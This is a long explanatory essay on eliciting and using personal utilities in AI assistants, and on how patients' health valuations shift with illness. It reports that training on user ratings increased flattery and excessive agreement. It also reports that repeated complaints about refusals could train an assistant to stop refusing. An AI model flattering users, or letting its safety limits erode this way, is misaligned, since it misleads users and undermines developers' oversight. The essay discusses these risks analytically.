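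Appropriate treatment is also a doubtful measure of success for an assistant that serves one person. Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues (2005), in *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation*, begin by observing that patients' preferences and experts' guidelines may differ. If a trial counts following the guideline as success, a patient who understands the risks and sensibly refuses the drug counts as a failure.

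### When the patient rejects the advice

Suppose an assistant recommends treatment to the arthritis patient because their time trade-off gave a utility of 0.80, below the treatment's 0.85. The patient understands the recommendation but refuses. The measured utility and the refusal are both imperfect evidence of what the patient values.

If the measurement has a typical error of 0.144 and the assistant knows nothing else about the patient, there is a 36% chance that the true utility is above 0.85 and refusing is right. Suppose also that patients' considered decisions match their true values 80% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The chance that refusing is right then becomes

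(0.36 × 0.8) / (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2) = 0.69

So the refusal should change the assistant's conclusion. If the measured utility had been 0.50, the same calculation would still favor treatment by about 97% to 3%. A refusal would then suggest that the patient had misunderstood something or that the questions had left something out.

The 80% is a guess, and a frightened patient might do worse. But even a large gap between the advice and the decision only justifies asking more questions. The patient may have thought that the 15% risk of death applied every year, in which case an explanation could change the decision. Or they may want to wait until a child has finished school. The description of the outcomes didn't include that reason, so the assistant should add it and recalculate. If a patient who is able to decide still refuses, the assistant should accept the refusal, because the utilities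 were only meant to represent what the patient wants.

### Patients who can't decide for themselves

About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when doctors need a decision, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most people haven't written down their wishes in advance (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*), and those who have often didn't foresee the situation they are in. Doctors then usually ask a family member to choose what the patient would have chosen.

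*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives and other representatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes them as no more reliable than chance. For a yes-or-no question, being right two-thirds of the time is better than chance, but it may be no better than guessing what most patients want. The same article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unexpected ways, so even a relative who remembered the patient's earlier wishes perfectly would make mistakes.

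*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that making these decisions is also very stressful for families. One proposed remedy is a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model trained further on a patient's own messages and other digital records. There is no good evidence yet that it would be more accurate than a relative. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, published in June 2026, states that research has yet to show how AI predictions compare with those of family members.

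Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor is unnecessary if the patient's messages show what they would want, because relatives and doctors can read the messages themselves, with more context than the model's answer preserves. If the messages don't show this, the predictor is unhelpful because it can only use what similar people want, while its answer seems based on knowledge of the patient.

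In the study by Su and colleagues, an hour of interview didn't help GPT-5 predict how a healthy person would resolve a dilemma. A model might still predict a patient's choices by combining many weak hints scattered over thousands of messages, but this result isn't encouraging. Answers to trade-off questions, stored while the patient was well, would be more direct evidence. Marchegiani's argument suggests that the family should see those answers and not only a prediction made from them.

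A fair test would start with patients who can still make their own decisions. They would say what treatment they would want in several hypothetical situations, then answer again some weeks later. A relative, a model given the patient's records and a model given only the patient's age, sex and illness would each predict the answers. If the model with the records didn't predict better than the other model, the records would have added nothing. Even if it clearly did, the test would have covered only hypothetical illnesses, because a patient who never regains the ability to decide can't confirm that a prediction was right.

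## Turning the answers into an assistant's behaviour

Once an assistant has the arthritis patient's utility, it can advise on the treatment with a line of arithmetic, but most requests can't be answered that way. A user who asks whether to leave a job gets a written answer from a language model, and the user's values can affect that answer only through the model's input text or its training.

No published study appears to feed standard gamble or time trade-off answers into a general-purpose assistant. Chajewska and colleagues' program uses standard gambles, but it advises on a single medical decision. Outside health, *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) applies standard gambles to a software toolbar that makes suggestions. In each gamble, the user works with the software repeatedly and gets the best version of the toolbar in a share p of cases and the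 worst in the rest. Evidence on assistants comes from other kinds of answers, such as questionnaire responses and ratings.

### A profile in the prompt

The simplest method is to describe the user's values in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The values are usually put into words, which loses precision. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned survey answers into short descriptions, so that a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". In the same way, utilities of 0.80 and 0.90 might both become "copes fairly well with arthritis", even though the patient should have the treatment at 0.80 but not at 0.90. A prompt can also contain the numbers, but it's safer to let a separate program do the calculation and have the language model explain the result.

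A full profile also includes a lot that has nothing to do with the request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether it helps to leave that out. They started with 959 Americans who had filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, such as security, achievement and care for others, and picked 152 of these real profiles that differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. For each scenario, a program then calculated

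priority = importance of the value to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is measured against the user's own average, so it can be negative, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone scores 0.8 on security, 0.5 on independence, −0.6 on achievement and 1.1 on caring, and asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. Security and independence are fully relevant, achievement is half relevant and caring isn't relevant. Multiplying importance by relevance gives priorities of 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and 0, so the prompt includes instructions to emphasize security and independence and play down achievement, and it omits caring even though the user scores highest on it.

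The table shows how closely the answers matched the users' values, measured as a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows how another language model rated the answers' logic on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
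| Relevant values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, plus extra training towards them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

An assistant should therefore probably select the trade-offs that are relevant to a request instead of passing on everything it has stored. But the people behind the profiles never saw these answers, and a language model scored how well they matched the profiles. When 51 people read some of the answers, they rated the selected values only 0.19 points more prominent on a six-point scale than in answers without personalization. The method also worked less well for users who put power, status or achievement first, perhaps because the model's ordinary training favours caring and caution.

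The questionnaire also doesn't measure exchange rates, such as how much salary the user would give up for security. The prompt could include such a rate in one sentence, but the number would have to come from a discrete choice experiment.

### Weights on several scores

A second route is to score each answer on several attributes, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and combine the scores using the user's weights. Developers can train the assistant to produce answers with a high total, or have it write several answers and pick the one with the highest total. This is the additive model again, so weights from swing weighting or a discrete choice experiment can be used directly. The model leaves out interactions between attributes and anything the scores don't measure. As with the spending limits, each weight holds only for the range the user had in mind.

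Zhang and colleagues, whose method avoids comparisons that a user's past choices already settle, used five scores: correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. They tested personalization with three language models in place of real users. On one benchmark, their method won only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points more often than the best alternative.

The scores don't need names, because a system can learn hidden features of answers from many people's choices and then fit a set of weights to each person. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that if users' weights vary enough to cover every feature that could change which answer is best, the total loss from wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. The intuition is that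 if everyone trades brevity against accuracy at the same rate, the system can learn only the combined effect of the two from their choices, so it can't separate them for someone who trades them differently.

So an unusual user can make the system better for others. But the proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the second best by a clear margin, which isn't true of close decisions like the arthritis patient's. Kang's experiments used simulated users, with ten in the main test.

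### A model fitted to one user

Instead of asking for weights, developers can fit a reward model to one user's choices between answers and train the assistant to score highly on it, or train the assistant directly on the choices. Both methods need comparisons, so someone must first convert a utility of 0.90 into pairs of answers that the patient would rank. The fitted numbers also have no plain meaning, so a user can't find and correct a mistake in them.

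*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the direct version with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a small open model without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people picked each version's first answer and, on a 100-point scale, how much higher or lower they rated that version than the ordinary model after a conversation.

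| Version | Picked first | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal settings for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on pooled ratings. The personal settings added about 1.5 points, and people said they would pay ten cents a week more for them. Putting participants' descriptions of their preferences in the prompt made the answers worse. Those answers were also shorter, which explains much of the decline. The descriptions weren't badly out of date, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. Stronger models would probably make better use of them.

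The study mostly measured how much people liked the answers. It can't show whether someone with unusual values would get better advice on a hard decision, the case where personal utilities should matter most.

### Learning from everyday conversations

Users also correct their assistants in ordinary conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these corrections into training. Suppose a model drafts an email that starts with "Hey", a word to which it gave a probability of 20%, and the user asks for something more formal. The program shows the model that request and checks how likely it would now be to write the same word. If the probability drops to 5%, the training signal is

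log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39

so the model becomes less likely to write "Hey" in similar emails. Words that become more likely get a positive signal. If the user's next message is about something else, the signal is usually close to zero.

Training on 14,000 real conversations made one model slightly better on general benchmarks. The conversations came from many different people, in a collection that keeps only about 3% of a larger set, selected for signs of feedback. The test of personalization instead used a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, the adapted model's answers beat the original's over 85% of the time. Adapting a model to a real user may take much longer.

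This route doesn't require elicited values and has no natural way to use them. If a user complains that an email was too casual, the assistant learns which way to change it but not what the user would give up for the change. The assistant would still need a separate record of the arthritis patient's utility, because it couldn't infer that from corrections to emails.

### Acting on an uncertain value

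Whichever route the values take, the assistant has to act on an estimate. Suppose its best estimate of the arthritis patient's utility is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.14, about the size of the error in the Beirut retest. Treatment, at 0.85, is then the better advice, but as before there is a 36% chance that the true utility is higher and the advice is wrong. In those cases the patient loses 0.095 on average, so the expected loss is

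0.36 × 0.095 = 0.034

Advising against the treatment would have an expected loss of 0.084. (These figures assume a normal curve, which runs past 1, the value of full health. Counting everything above 1 as 1 reduces the 0.034 to about 0.030.)

Over 25 years, a loss of 0.034 is worth about ten months in full health. That is also the most that further questions could save, on average. One more session with an independent error of the same size would save about 0.019, or nearly six months in full health, so the assistant should clearly ask again. What it does next depends on the answer:

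| Answers so far | New estimate | Chance that advising treatment is wrong | Expected loss | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 36% | 0.034 | Ask again |
| 0.80, then 0.70 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.008 | Recommend treatment and say how sure it is |
| 0.80, then 0.90 | 0.85 | 50% | 0.039 | Explain the trade-off and leave the choice open |

The patient makes the final decision in every case, and the table only determines how firmly the assistant should recommend an option. In the last case, asking about the same gamble again wouldn't remove the effect of a fear of loss, so it would be more useful to ask in a different form or talk with the patient about what they dread.

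The spending example needs much less care. The user's estimated weight on avoiding questions is 0.4, and the £50 limit is best for any weight between 0.22 and 0.73. If this estimate also has a standard deviation of 0.14, the chance that another limit would be better is about 11%, and the expected loss is 0.007 on the local scale, or about £1.10 a month at the user's estimated weights.

The same user would pay £2.50 a month to avoid one question a week, which is about 60p per question. A single question that settled the matter would pay for itself within a month. A survey of twelve questions would cost about £7 in annoyance and take at least six months to pay off. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that a system can safely ignore information that costs more to obtain than it adds to the value of the decision. The assistant should set the limit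 at £50, perhaps after one question, and show the user how to change it. If the limit is wrong, the user loses a few pounds and can correct it, whereas the arthritis patient can't undo a fatal treatment.

### Asking or inferring

An assistant could avoid these drawbacks by inferring values from what the user does. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people asked an assistant for relationship advice over five days. One group's assistant used an intake survey that took a median of 26 minutes, another's used summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how useful, competent or close to them people found the assistant. The two kinds of personalization led to some differences in how people shared information and responded to advice, but the trial wasn't designed to show which kind captured people's values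 more accurately.

Asking users for their preferences takes more effort than inferring them, but people prefer to be asked. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of methods that use stated preferences or ratings at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history. They had reason to be wary of inference, because users who answer a question at least know what they have revealed, while a system can, as Gârbacea points out, infer political views, health conditions or financial status from seemingly innocent preferences.

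Stored answers need protection too. A shop that knew the user would pay £6 to skip ten minutes of questions could make its checkout slow and charge £5 for a fast one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a value profile can help anyone who wants to persuade the person it describes. They think a profile should be used only with the user's informed consent, which the user can withdraw.

Each source of evidence has its own errors. Answers depend on wording and aren't always consistent. In PRISM-X, the model participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Their behaviour was a poorer guide to their stated favourite. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched it only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among the four. People may write more to a model because its replies are good or because they keep having to clarify what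 they meant.

A small experiment in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows how to compare people's answers directly with their behaviour. Fifteen people each answered eight standard gamble questions, and the researchers checked the resulting utility functions, along with three standard curves, against the same people's behaviour. An assistant could run this kind of check for everyday decisions, where behaviour is plentiful. It couldn't for the arthritis treatment, because the patient has no history of accepting or refusing a 15% risk of death.

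When both sources are available, the assistant can give each a weight of 1 divided by its squared error. Suppose the user says that avoiding a weekly question is worth £2.50 a month, with an error of £1, and their behaviour suggests £1, with an error of £2. The combined estimate is

(2.50 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = £2.20

Averaging the two estimates works if their errors are random and independent. If behaviour instead suggested £8 with an error of £1, the gap from the £2.50 implied by the user's answers would be £5.50, almost four times what the errors should produce. Averaging would then give £5.25, which neither source supports. The user may have been in a hurry all week, or the question may have left something out, so the assistant should ask the user about the difference.

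### Optimizing the wrong weight

An error in a user's weights can do a lot of damage if the assistant optimises strictly for them. Suppose it estimates the user's weight on avoiding questions as 0.75, when the true weight is 0.4. The £200 limit then scores 0.75 and the £50 limit 0.725, so the assistant switches to £200 for an apparent gain of 0.025. Under the true weight, the switch lowers the user's utility from 0.76 to 0.40.

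The danger increases when the assistant can invent options that the questions didn't cover. The worst level of unwanted spending in the user's questions was £100 a month, which scored 0. If the program also gives £400 a month a score of 0, it treats the extra £300 as harmless. A limit of £1,000 that removes the last weekly question would then look like an improvement. The assistant should ask the user before going beyond the measured range.

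In training, the strength of optimization is a number that developers choose. Under the rule in Kang's analysis,

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(η × score)

where η sets how hard the training pushes. The annotators' 60 to 40 split gave direct answers a lead of 0.41. If the original model is equally likely to give either kind, it will give direct answers 60% of the time when η is 1 and 98% of the time when η is 10.

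PRISM-X found signs of this problem with real people. Training on ratings raised flattery and excessive agreement by half a point on a ten-point scale, and made the models more likely to act like a friend. People gave both traits higher ratings. They also preferred longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being picked. A model trained harder on such ratings would probably flatter more, and the user's own choices would seem to justify the flattery.

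One protection is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the utility the user loses compared with the best choice. Wang and Boutilier use this rule when a system knows only part of a user's utility function, and pick standard gamble questions that reduce the worst-case regret. If the weight on avoiding questions could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the regret is at most 0.08 for the £50 limit but could reach 0.60 for either the £10 or the £200 limit. The assistant would therefore choose £50 even if its best guess for the weight were 0.75. This rule can be too cautious when the extreme weights are very unlikely, but that caution is reasonable when the user would find a mistake hard to reverse.

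### Limits that protect other people

Even a perfect measurement of the user's values leaves out everyone else's. The shopping assistant's user might be happy to claim a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The calculation would favour the false claim because the seller's loss isn't part of the user's utility. The assistant has to remove such options before it compares the rest, as it does with options the user refuses on principle, except that the user can't lift this restriction.

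Gârbacea sets the limits of personalization by who bears the effects. Tone, format and level of detail mostly affect the user, so an assistant can adapt them freely. Advice on sensitive or value-laden topics needs safeguards, such as telling the user that the advice is personalized. Factual accuracy and protection from harm should be the same for everyone. If the arthritis patient wants reassurance, the assistant can describe a 15% risk of death in kinder words, but it can't call the risk small or leave it out.

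Some of a user's preferences also affect other people. A preference for blunt emails affects the colleagues who receive them, and a preference for risky investments may affect a partner. Refusing every choice that affects someone else would leave little to personalize. In such cases, the assistant could mention the other person's interest and refuse only when the choice would seriously harm them or violate their rights.

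The training must also not be able to change the assistant's limits. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant corrections from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. A user who complained about every refusal could gradually train the assistant to stop refusing. Developers therefore need to test an adapted assistant against the same safety standards as the original, and repeat the tests as it continues to learn.

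## How values change as people adapt to illness

Suppose a healthy user tells an assistant that ten years in a wheelchair would be worth five years in full health, which gives life in a wheelchair a utility of 0.5. An accident then leaves the user unable to walk. Two years later, the assistant asks the same question and the user says eight years, a utility of 0.8. The change could be noise, so the assistant repeats the question on other days, and the answers stay close to 0.8.

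Surgeons now offer an operation with a 65% chance of full recovery and a 35% risk of death. Its utility is 0.65.

| Answer the assistant uses | Utility of staying as they are | Utility of the operation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.50 | 0.65 | Have the operation |
| Two years after it | 0.80 | 0.65 | Stay as they are |

Over 20 years, the difference of 0.15 is worth three years in full health, which the user gains or loses depending on which answer is right. Many other decisions would be the same with either answer. For example, an operation is worth having under both if its risk of death is below 20%, and not worth having under either if the risk is above 50%.

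Patients often value life with their condition more highly than healthy people do when they imagine it. This gap has several possible causes, and only some of them mean that, for example, a user's life in a wheelchair turned out better than they expected.

### The size of the gap

In a 2010 meta-analysis of 30 studies, Peeters and Stiggelbout compared the values of patients and non-patients. Peeters included the analysis in *Mind the gap* (2011).

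| Method | How much higher patients' values were | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.05 | 25 |
| Rating scale | 0.04 | 22 |
| Standard gamble | 0.01 (not significant) | 24 |

The non-patients included doctors and relatives as well as the general public. When patients were compared with only the general public, the gap on the rating scale was 0.07. Peeters suspects that the standard gamble shows no gap because dislike of risk pushes everyone's answers towards the top of the scale.

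With the time trade-off, the gap between the two groups was only 0.02 when both valued a written description, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. The larger gap is close to the change of 0.3 in the wheelchair example, but it comes from just three comparisons, and Peeters says it needs confirming.

An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. It found no significant gap, even when patients valued their own health. Peeters attributes the disagreement partly to newer studies and partly to Dolders and colleagues counting several results from one study. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* found that the public consistently gave lower time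 trade-off values than survivors did, but it also cites a study in which the public gave higher values than patients with bowel or breast cancer.

The gap can also depend on how the question is asked. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, asked 48 cancer patients, 27 arthritis patients and 212 members of the Dutch public to judge the same 17 health states. The groups ranked the states in much the same order and placed them at similar points on a rating scale. But in the time trade-off, patients gave almost every state a higher value. The patients were about 20 years older on average, and the researchers didn't adjust for age, so the higher values may reflect how patients felt about giving up years of life rather than how they saw the illnesses.

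An assistant can't predict from these averages how one user's values will change. An average gap of 0.05 would appear if everyone's value rose by 0.05, but also if half rose by 0.25 and half fell by 0.15. The studies also compare different people, so they can't show that anyone's values changed.

### Mood on dialysis

Many people with serious, lasting disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life, although most outsiders would consider such a life undesirable. This is usually called the disability paradox. Researchers have observed a similar disagreement about other conditions, including cancer, stroke and arthritis (Graham, 2021, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*).

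One explanation is that patients really do feel better than healthy people expect. To test it, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured people's moods as they happened. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure, who needed about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and matched each one with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, about once every 90 minutes for most of them. At each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their average mood in other circumstances:

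| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured mood | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for their own typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference of 0.13 in measured mood wasn't statistically significant. With 49 pairs, the true difference could be as large as about 0.3, but that is still much smaller than the drop of more than a full point that the healthy participants expected from dialysis. They also predicted that life on dialysis would be mostly unpleasant, when the patients' lives were mostly pleasant.

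Mood varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group, so a randomly chosen patient would have been in a better mood than a randomly chosen healthy person roughly 43% of the time. An assistant can therefore infer very little about a user's happiness from the fact that they are on dialysis.

Only 35% of the invited patients agreed to take part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood in a short questionnaire. A bigger limitation is that nobody measured the patients' moods before their kidneys failed. The study gives good evidence that healthy people's forecasts are too gloomy, but weaker evidence about how far any one patient's mood had recovered.

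If adapting to illness raises the utilities people give, those who adapt easily should give higher utilities. In *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* (2010), Peeters, Ranchor and colleagues interviewed 125 Dutch patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who valued their own health at an average of 0.77 in the time trade-off. The researchers combined measures of self-esteem, optimism and sense of control into a score for the ability to adapt. Patients with higher scores gave higher utilities. But once the researchers took physical and mental health into account, the score explained none of the remaining variation in time trade-off values, and only another 5% of the variation on a rating scale.

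They suggest that people who adapt well have better mental health, which then raises their utilities. That is plausible, but good mental health may also make people more optimistic, and a single round of interviews can't show which came first. Physical and mental health together explained only 19% of the variation in time trade-off answers, so an assistant couldn't work out a user's answer from a health questionnaire.

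### Changes in how people use the scale

The user in the wheelchair may also have started to use the scale differently. This is called a response shift, a change in the standards, priorities or concepts behind a person's answers. The user's standards change if "full health" comes to mean being as healthy as anyone could expect at their age. Their priorities change if they now care less about walking and more about friends. Their concepts change if "getting about" no longer means going on foot. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of a change in concepts, in which a patient with a spinal cord injury read a question about walking as one about "wheeling".

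A change in standards, unlike a change in priorities, can alter the measured utility without any real change in what the user wants. Suppose the user now pictures "full health" as a state they would have valued at 0.9 before the accident. Eight years in that state are worth 7.2 years on the old scale, so the utility of life in a wheelchair is 0.72 rather than 0.8. This is still above the operation's 0.65, and the advice would change back only if the new idea of full health were worth less than about 0.81 on the old scale.

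*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a direct test for changed standards. Patients with diabetes or emphysema, a lung disease, and people without these illnesses first rated 26 circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and paralysis of all four limbs. They then rated the quality of life with one of the two illnesses. The patients gave their own illness a higher score than the other people did, but they didn't give higher scores to everything, as they should have if illness had made them more generous raters. They also ranked their illness as less bad relative to the other circumstances, and stretching the rating scale can't change that order.

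Loewenstein and Ubel found that people's standards do change: older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people and therefore report less of a decline. But this explained only part of the difference between what people predict and what they later report.

Researchers also checked whether patients claim to be happier than they are when talking to researchers. In a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease, half heard that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from a university studying life satisfaction. Both groups reported the same average satisfaction.

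An assistant could run a shorter version of the 26-circumstance test on a single user. It would ask a healthy user to rate life in a wheelchair, life with deafness and life with a two-hour commute, then ask again if an accident left the user in a wheelchair. If all three ratings rise by a similar amount, the user is probably reading the scale differently. If only the wheelchair rating rises, the user's view of that life has changed. With one person and three items, noise could easily produce either pattern, so the assistant would need more items or several rounds.

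Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, argues that a suitable method could largely remove the effect of adaptation. Patients would say whether other described health states are better or worse than their own, instead of rating their own health with a number. This should remove differences in how people use numbers, but it wouldn't remove a change in priorities, because someone who has stopped caring about walking will also compare the states differently.

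Loss aversion could produce a gap too. Peeters suggests that patients value a state more highly once they "own" it. Before the accident, the user was healthy and had no life in a wheelchair to protect. Two years later, that life is the starting point, and the user sees the years given up in the time trade-off as a loss. Correcting for average loss aversion would lower the 0.8 to 0.64, as it did for the arthritis patient. This is just below 0.65, so the operation would again be the better choice. The assistant should therefore also ask the question in reverse.

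### What healthy people leave out

The remaining explanations attribute the mistake to healthy people. Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, describe the focusing illusion, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. A healthy person who imagines using a wheelchair thinks of stairs and football, and forgets that meals, music and conversation would be much the same. However, Riis and colleagues mention two earlier studies that make the focusing illusion a less likely cause of the gap.

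Healthy people may also imagine the onset of a condition rather than years of living with it. Brazier and colleagues give the example of someone who reads a description of blindness and might react to the thought of going blind. Patients, by contrast, have had time to learn new skills, take up different activities and lower their expectations.

Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether people give better answers if they think about adaptation first. Participants recalled good and bad events and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they would have predicted. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paralysed legs or an amputation below the knee. In a later experiment, other participants each valued one of four conditions with the standard gamble or the time trade-off, with or without the exercise. The exercise had no significant effect on the results of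 either method for any condition.

So people can learn that they would be happier with a condition than they thought and still be willing to give up as much to avoid it. An assistant should probably tell a healthy user that most people in wheelchairs report good lives, but it shouldn't expect this to raise the value the user gives to life in a wheelchair from 0.5 to 0.8.

Another possibility is that the two groups are valuing different things, because a few lines about mobility and pain leave out most of what a patient knows. *Summary & General Discussion*, the closing chapter of Peeters's thesis, reports an attempt to add details that mattered to each person to the descriptions. If short descriptions were the problem, values for the fuller ones should have been closer to patients' values for their own health. Instead, patients valued their actual health lower than the fuller description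 of it. Adding only negative details didn't lower the values. The chapter concludes that the role of short descriptions remains unclear.

Patients can make these forecasting errors too when a treatment would replace a familiar condition with an unfamiliar one. Suppose the surgeons offer the wheelchair user a safe operation that restores walking but leaves constant ringing in the ears, and the user gives this new state a utility of 0.65. The 0.8 for the wheelchair is based on two years of experience, but the 0.65 is a guess. If the user adapted to the ringing and came to value that life at 0.85, the operation would have been the better choice. The assistant should therefore record whether the user has lived with each state or only imagined it. The forecasting problem doesn't arise for an operation with a 35% risk of death and otherwise full health, because death and full health are the fixed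 ends of the scale.

### Living well and still wanting a cure

Loewenstein and Ubel also asked people with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) to imagine that they had ten years left to live. The median patient would give up 18 of the 120 months to have normal bowel function again, which gives life with a colostomy a utility of 0.85. Yet these patients were in much the same mood as people without colostomies.

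Decision utility is the value an outcome has in a person's choices, and experience utility is how good the outcome is to live through. Mood reports through the day measure experience utility. The time trade-off and the standard gamble measure decision utility, even when patients value their own health, as Brazier and colleagues stress. To answer, a patient has to imagine full health, which may be as hard for someone who has been ill for decades as imagining illness is for a healthy person.

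For dialysis, utility based on mood differs greatly from utility based on choices. The difference in mood that Riis and colleagues measured is about 3% of their scale. But Loewenstein and Ubel cite a 1976 study by Torrance in which many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, which means a utility below 0.5. The studies are three decades apart, and dialysis has changed. Still, an assistant that went by mood alone would advise against almost any risk for a cure, while one that went by these patients' choices would accept a large risk.

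Part of the explanation may be that patients overestimate how much happier they would be if they were healthy. The dialysis patients' measured mood averaged 0.70, and they thought it would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill. Healthy people actually averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may imagine the joy of being cured and assume that it would last.

The other part reflects concerns that have little to do with mood. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people also care about what they can do, about meaning and about how their life goes as a whole. In one experiment, participants compared two imaginary patients who died at about 70, one of whom had a better final month. Three-quarters of participants were willing to shorten a healthy life for at least one such improvement, such as less pain or more support for the family. The typical participant gave up more than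 seven months to improve a single month, which suggests that people care about how their lives end and not only about the sum of good and bad moments.

An assistant can ask about both parts. If the user in the wheelchair wants the operation, it could ask, "What would you do that you can't do now?" A user who answers "climb mountains again" is describing a loss that remains even if they are happy. If they answer "I'd finally be happy," they may be making the same error as the dialysis patients, and the assistant could tell them about that study before they accept a 35% risk of death.

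### Remembering and predicting illness

People who have recovered from an illness have lived both with and without it, which might be a reason to prefer their values as a guide. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) used the time trade-off to measure how 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public valued life with a colostomy. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, and one close to the public's.

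Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients didn't remember how they had felt and relied instead on a general belief that colostomies make life worse. But the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. *Happily hopeless* followed people with new colostomies or similar operations. Its results supported the prediction that people whose operation was permanent would become happier than those whose operation might be reversed, because hope of a reversal keeps people from settling into their new life. The former patients may therefore have had worse experiences to remember. They may also have felt free to call the condition terrible once they no longer lived with it.

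To show that a person's values have changed, researchers have to follow the same person. In *After Adversity Strikes* (2011), Peeters, Smith and colleagues did this for people who had just had a limb amputated. About six weeks after surgery, the patients rated their lives and predicted their ratings for three months later. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | At first | Predicted | Three months later |
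|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 56.2 | 63.4 | 56.1 |
| Physical and social functioning | 53.0 | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| General health | 41.4 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The patients expected to improve in every respect, but they didn't improve in any. Many had other illnesses, which may explain why their general health declined. A second study followed 55 people with new colostomies, 38 of whom gave complete answers about well-being for the first month. They expected their well-being to rise by about ten points, but it rose by about four. Looking back, they thought it had risen by nine.

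Healthy people underestimate how much they would adapt to illness, while people who have just fallen ill overestimate it. A patient deciding in the first month whether to push for a reversal may put it off because they overestimate how much life with the colostomy will improve. The colostomy patients' memories also matched their expectations more closely than their earlier answers. If an assistant has saved a user's earlier answer with the date and exact wording, that record will be more accurate than the user's reply to "How did you feel about this a month ago?"

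Both studies measured well-being rather than utilities, and neither had data from before the operations. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* (Svedbom, Borgstöm and colleagues, 2022) followed the utilities of 4,683 patients with broken bones, mostly women over 60, in ten countries. The patients valued their own health with the time trade-off within two weeks of the fracture and up to three more times over 18 months. Problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities affected these values differently just after the fracture than later, which Svedbom and colleagues interpret as evidence of a response shift. But patients in the first two weeks may also have expected to heal soon, and the analysis can't separate that from a change in priorities.

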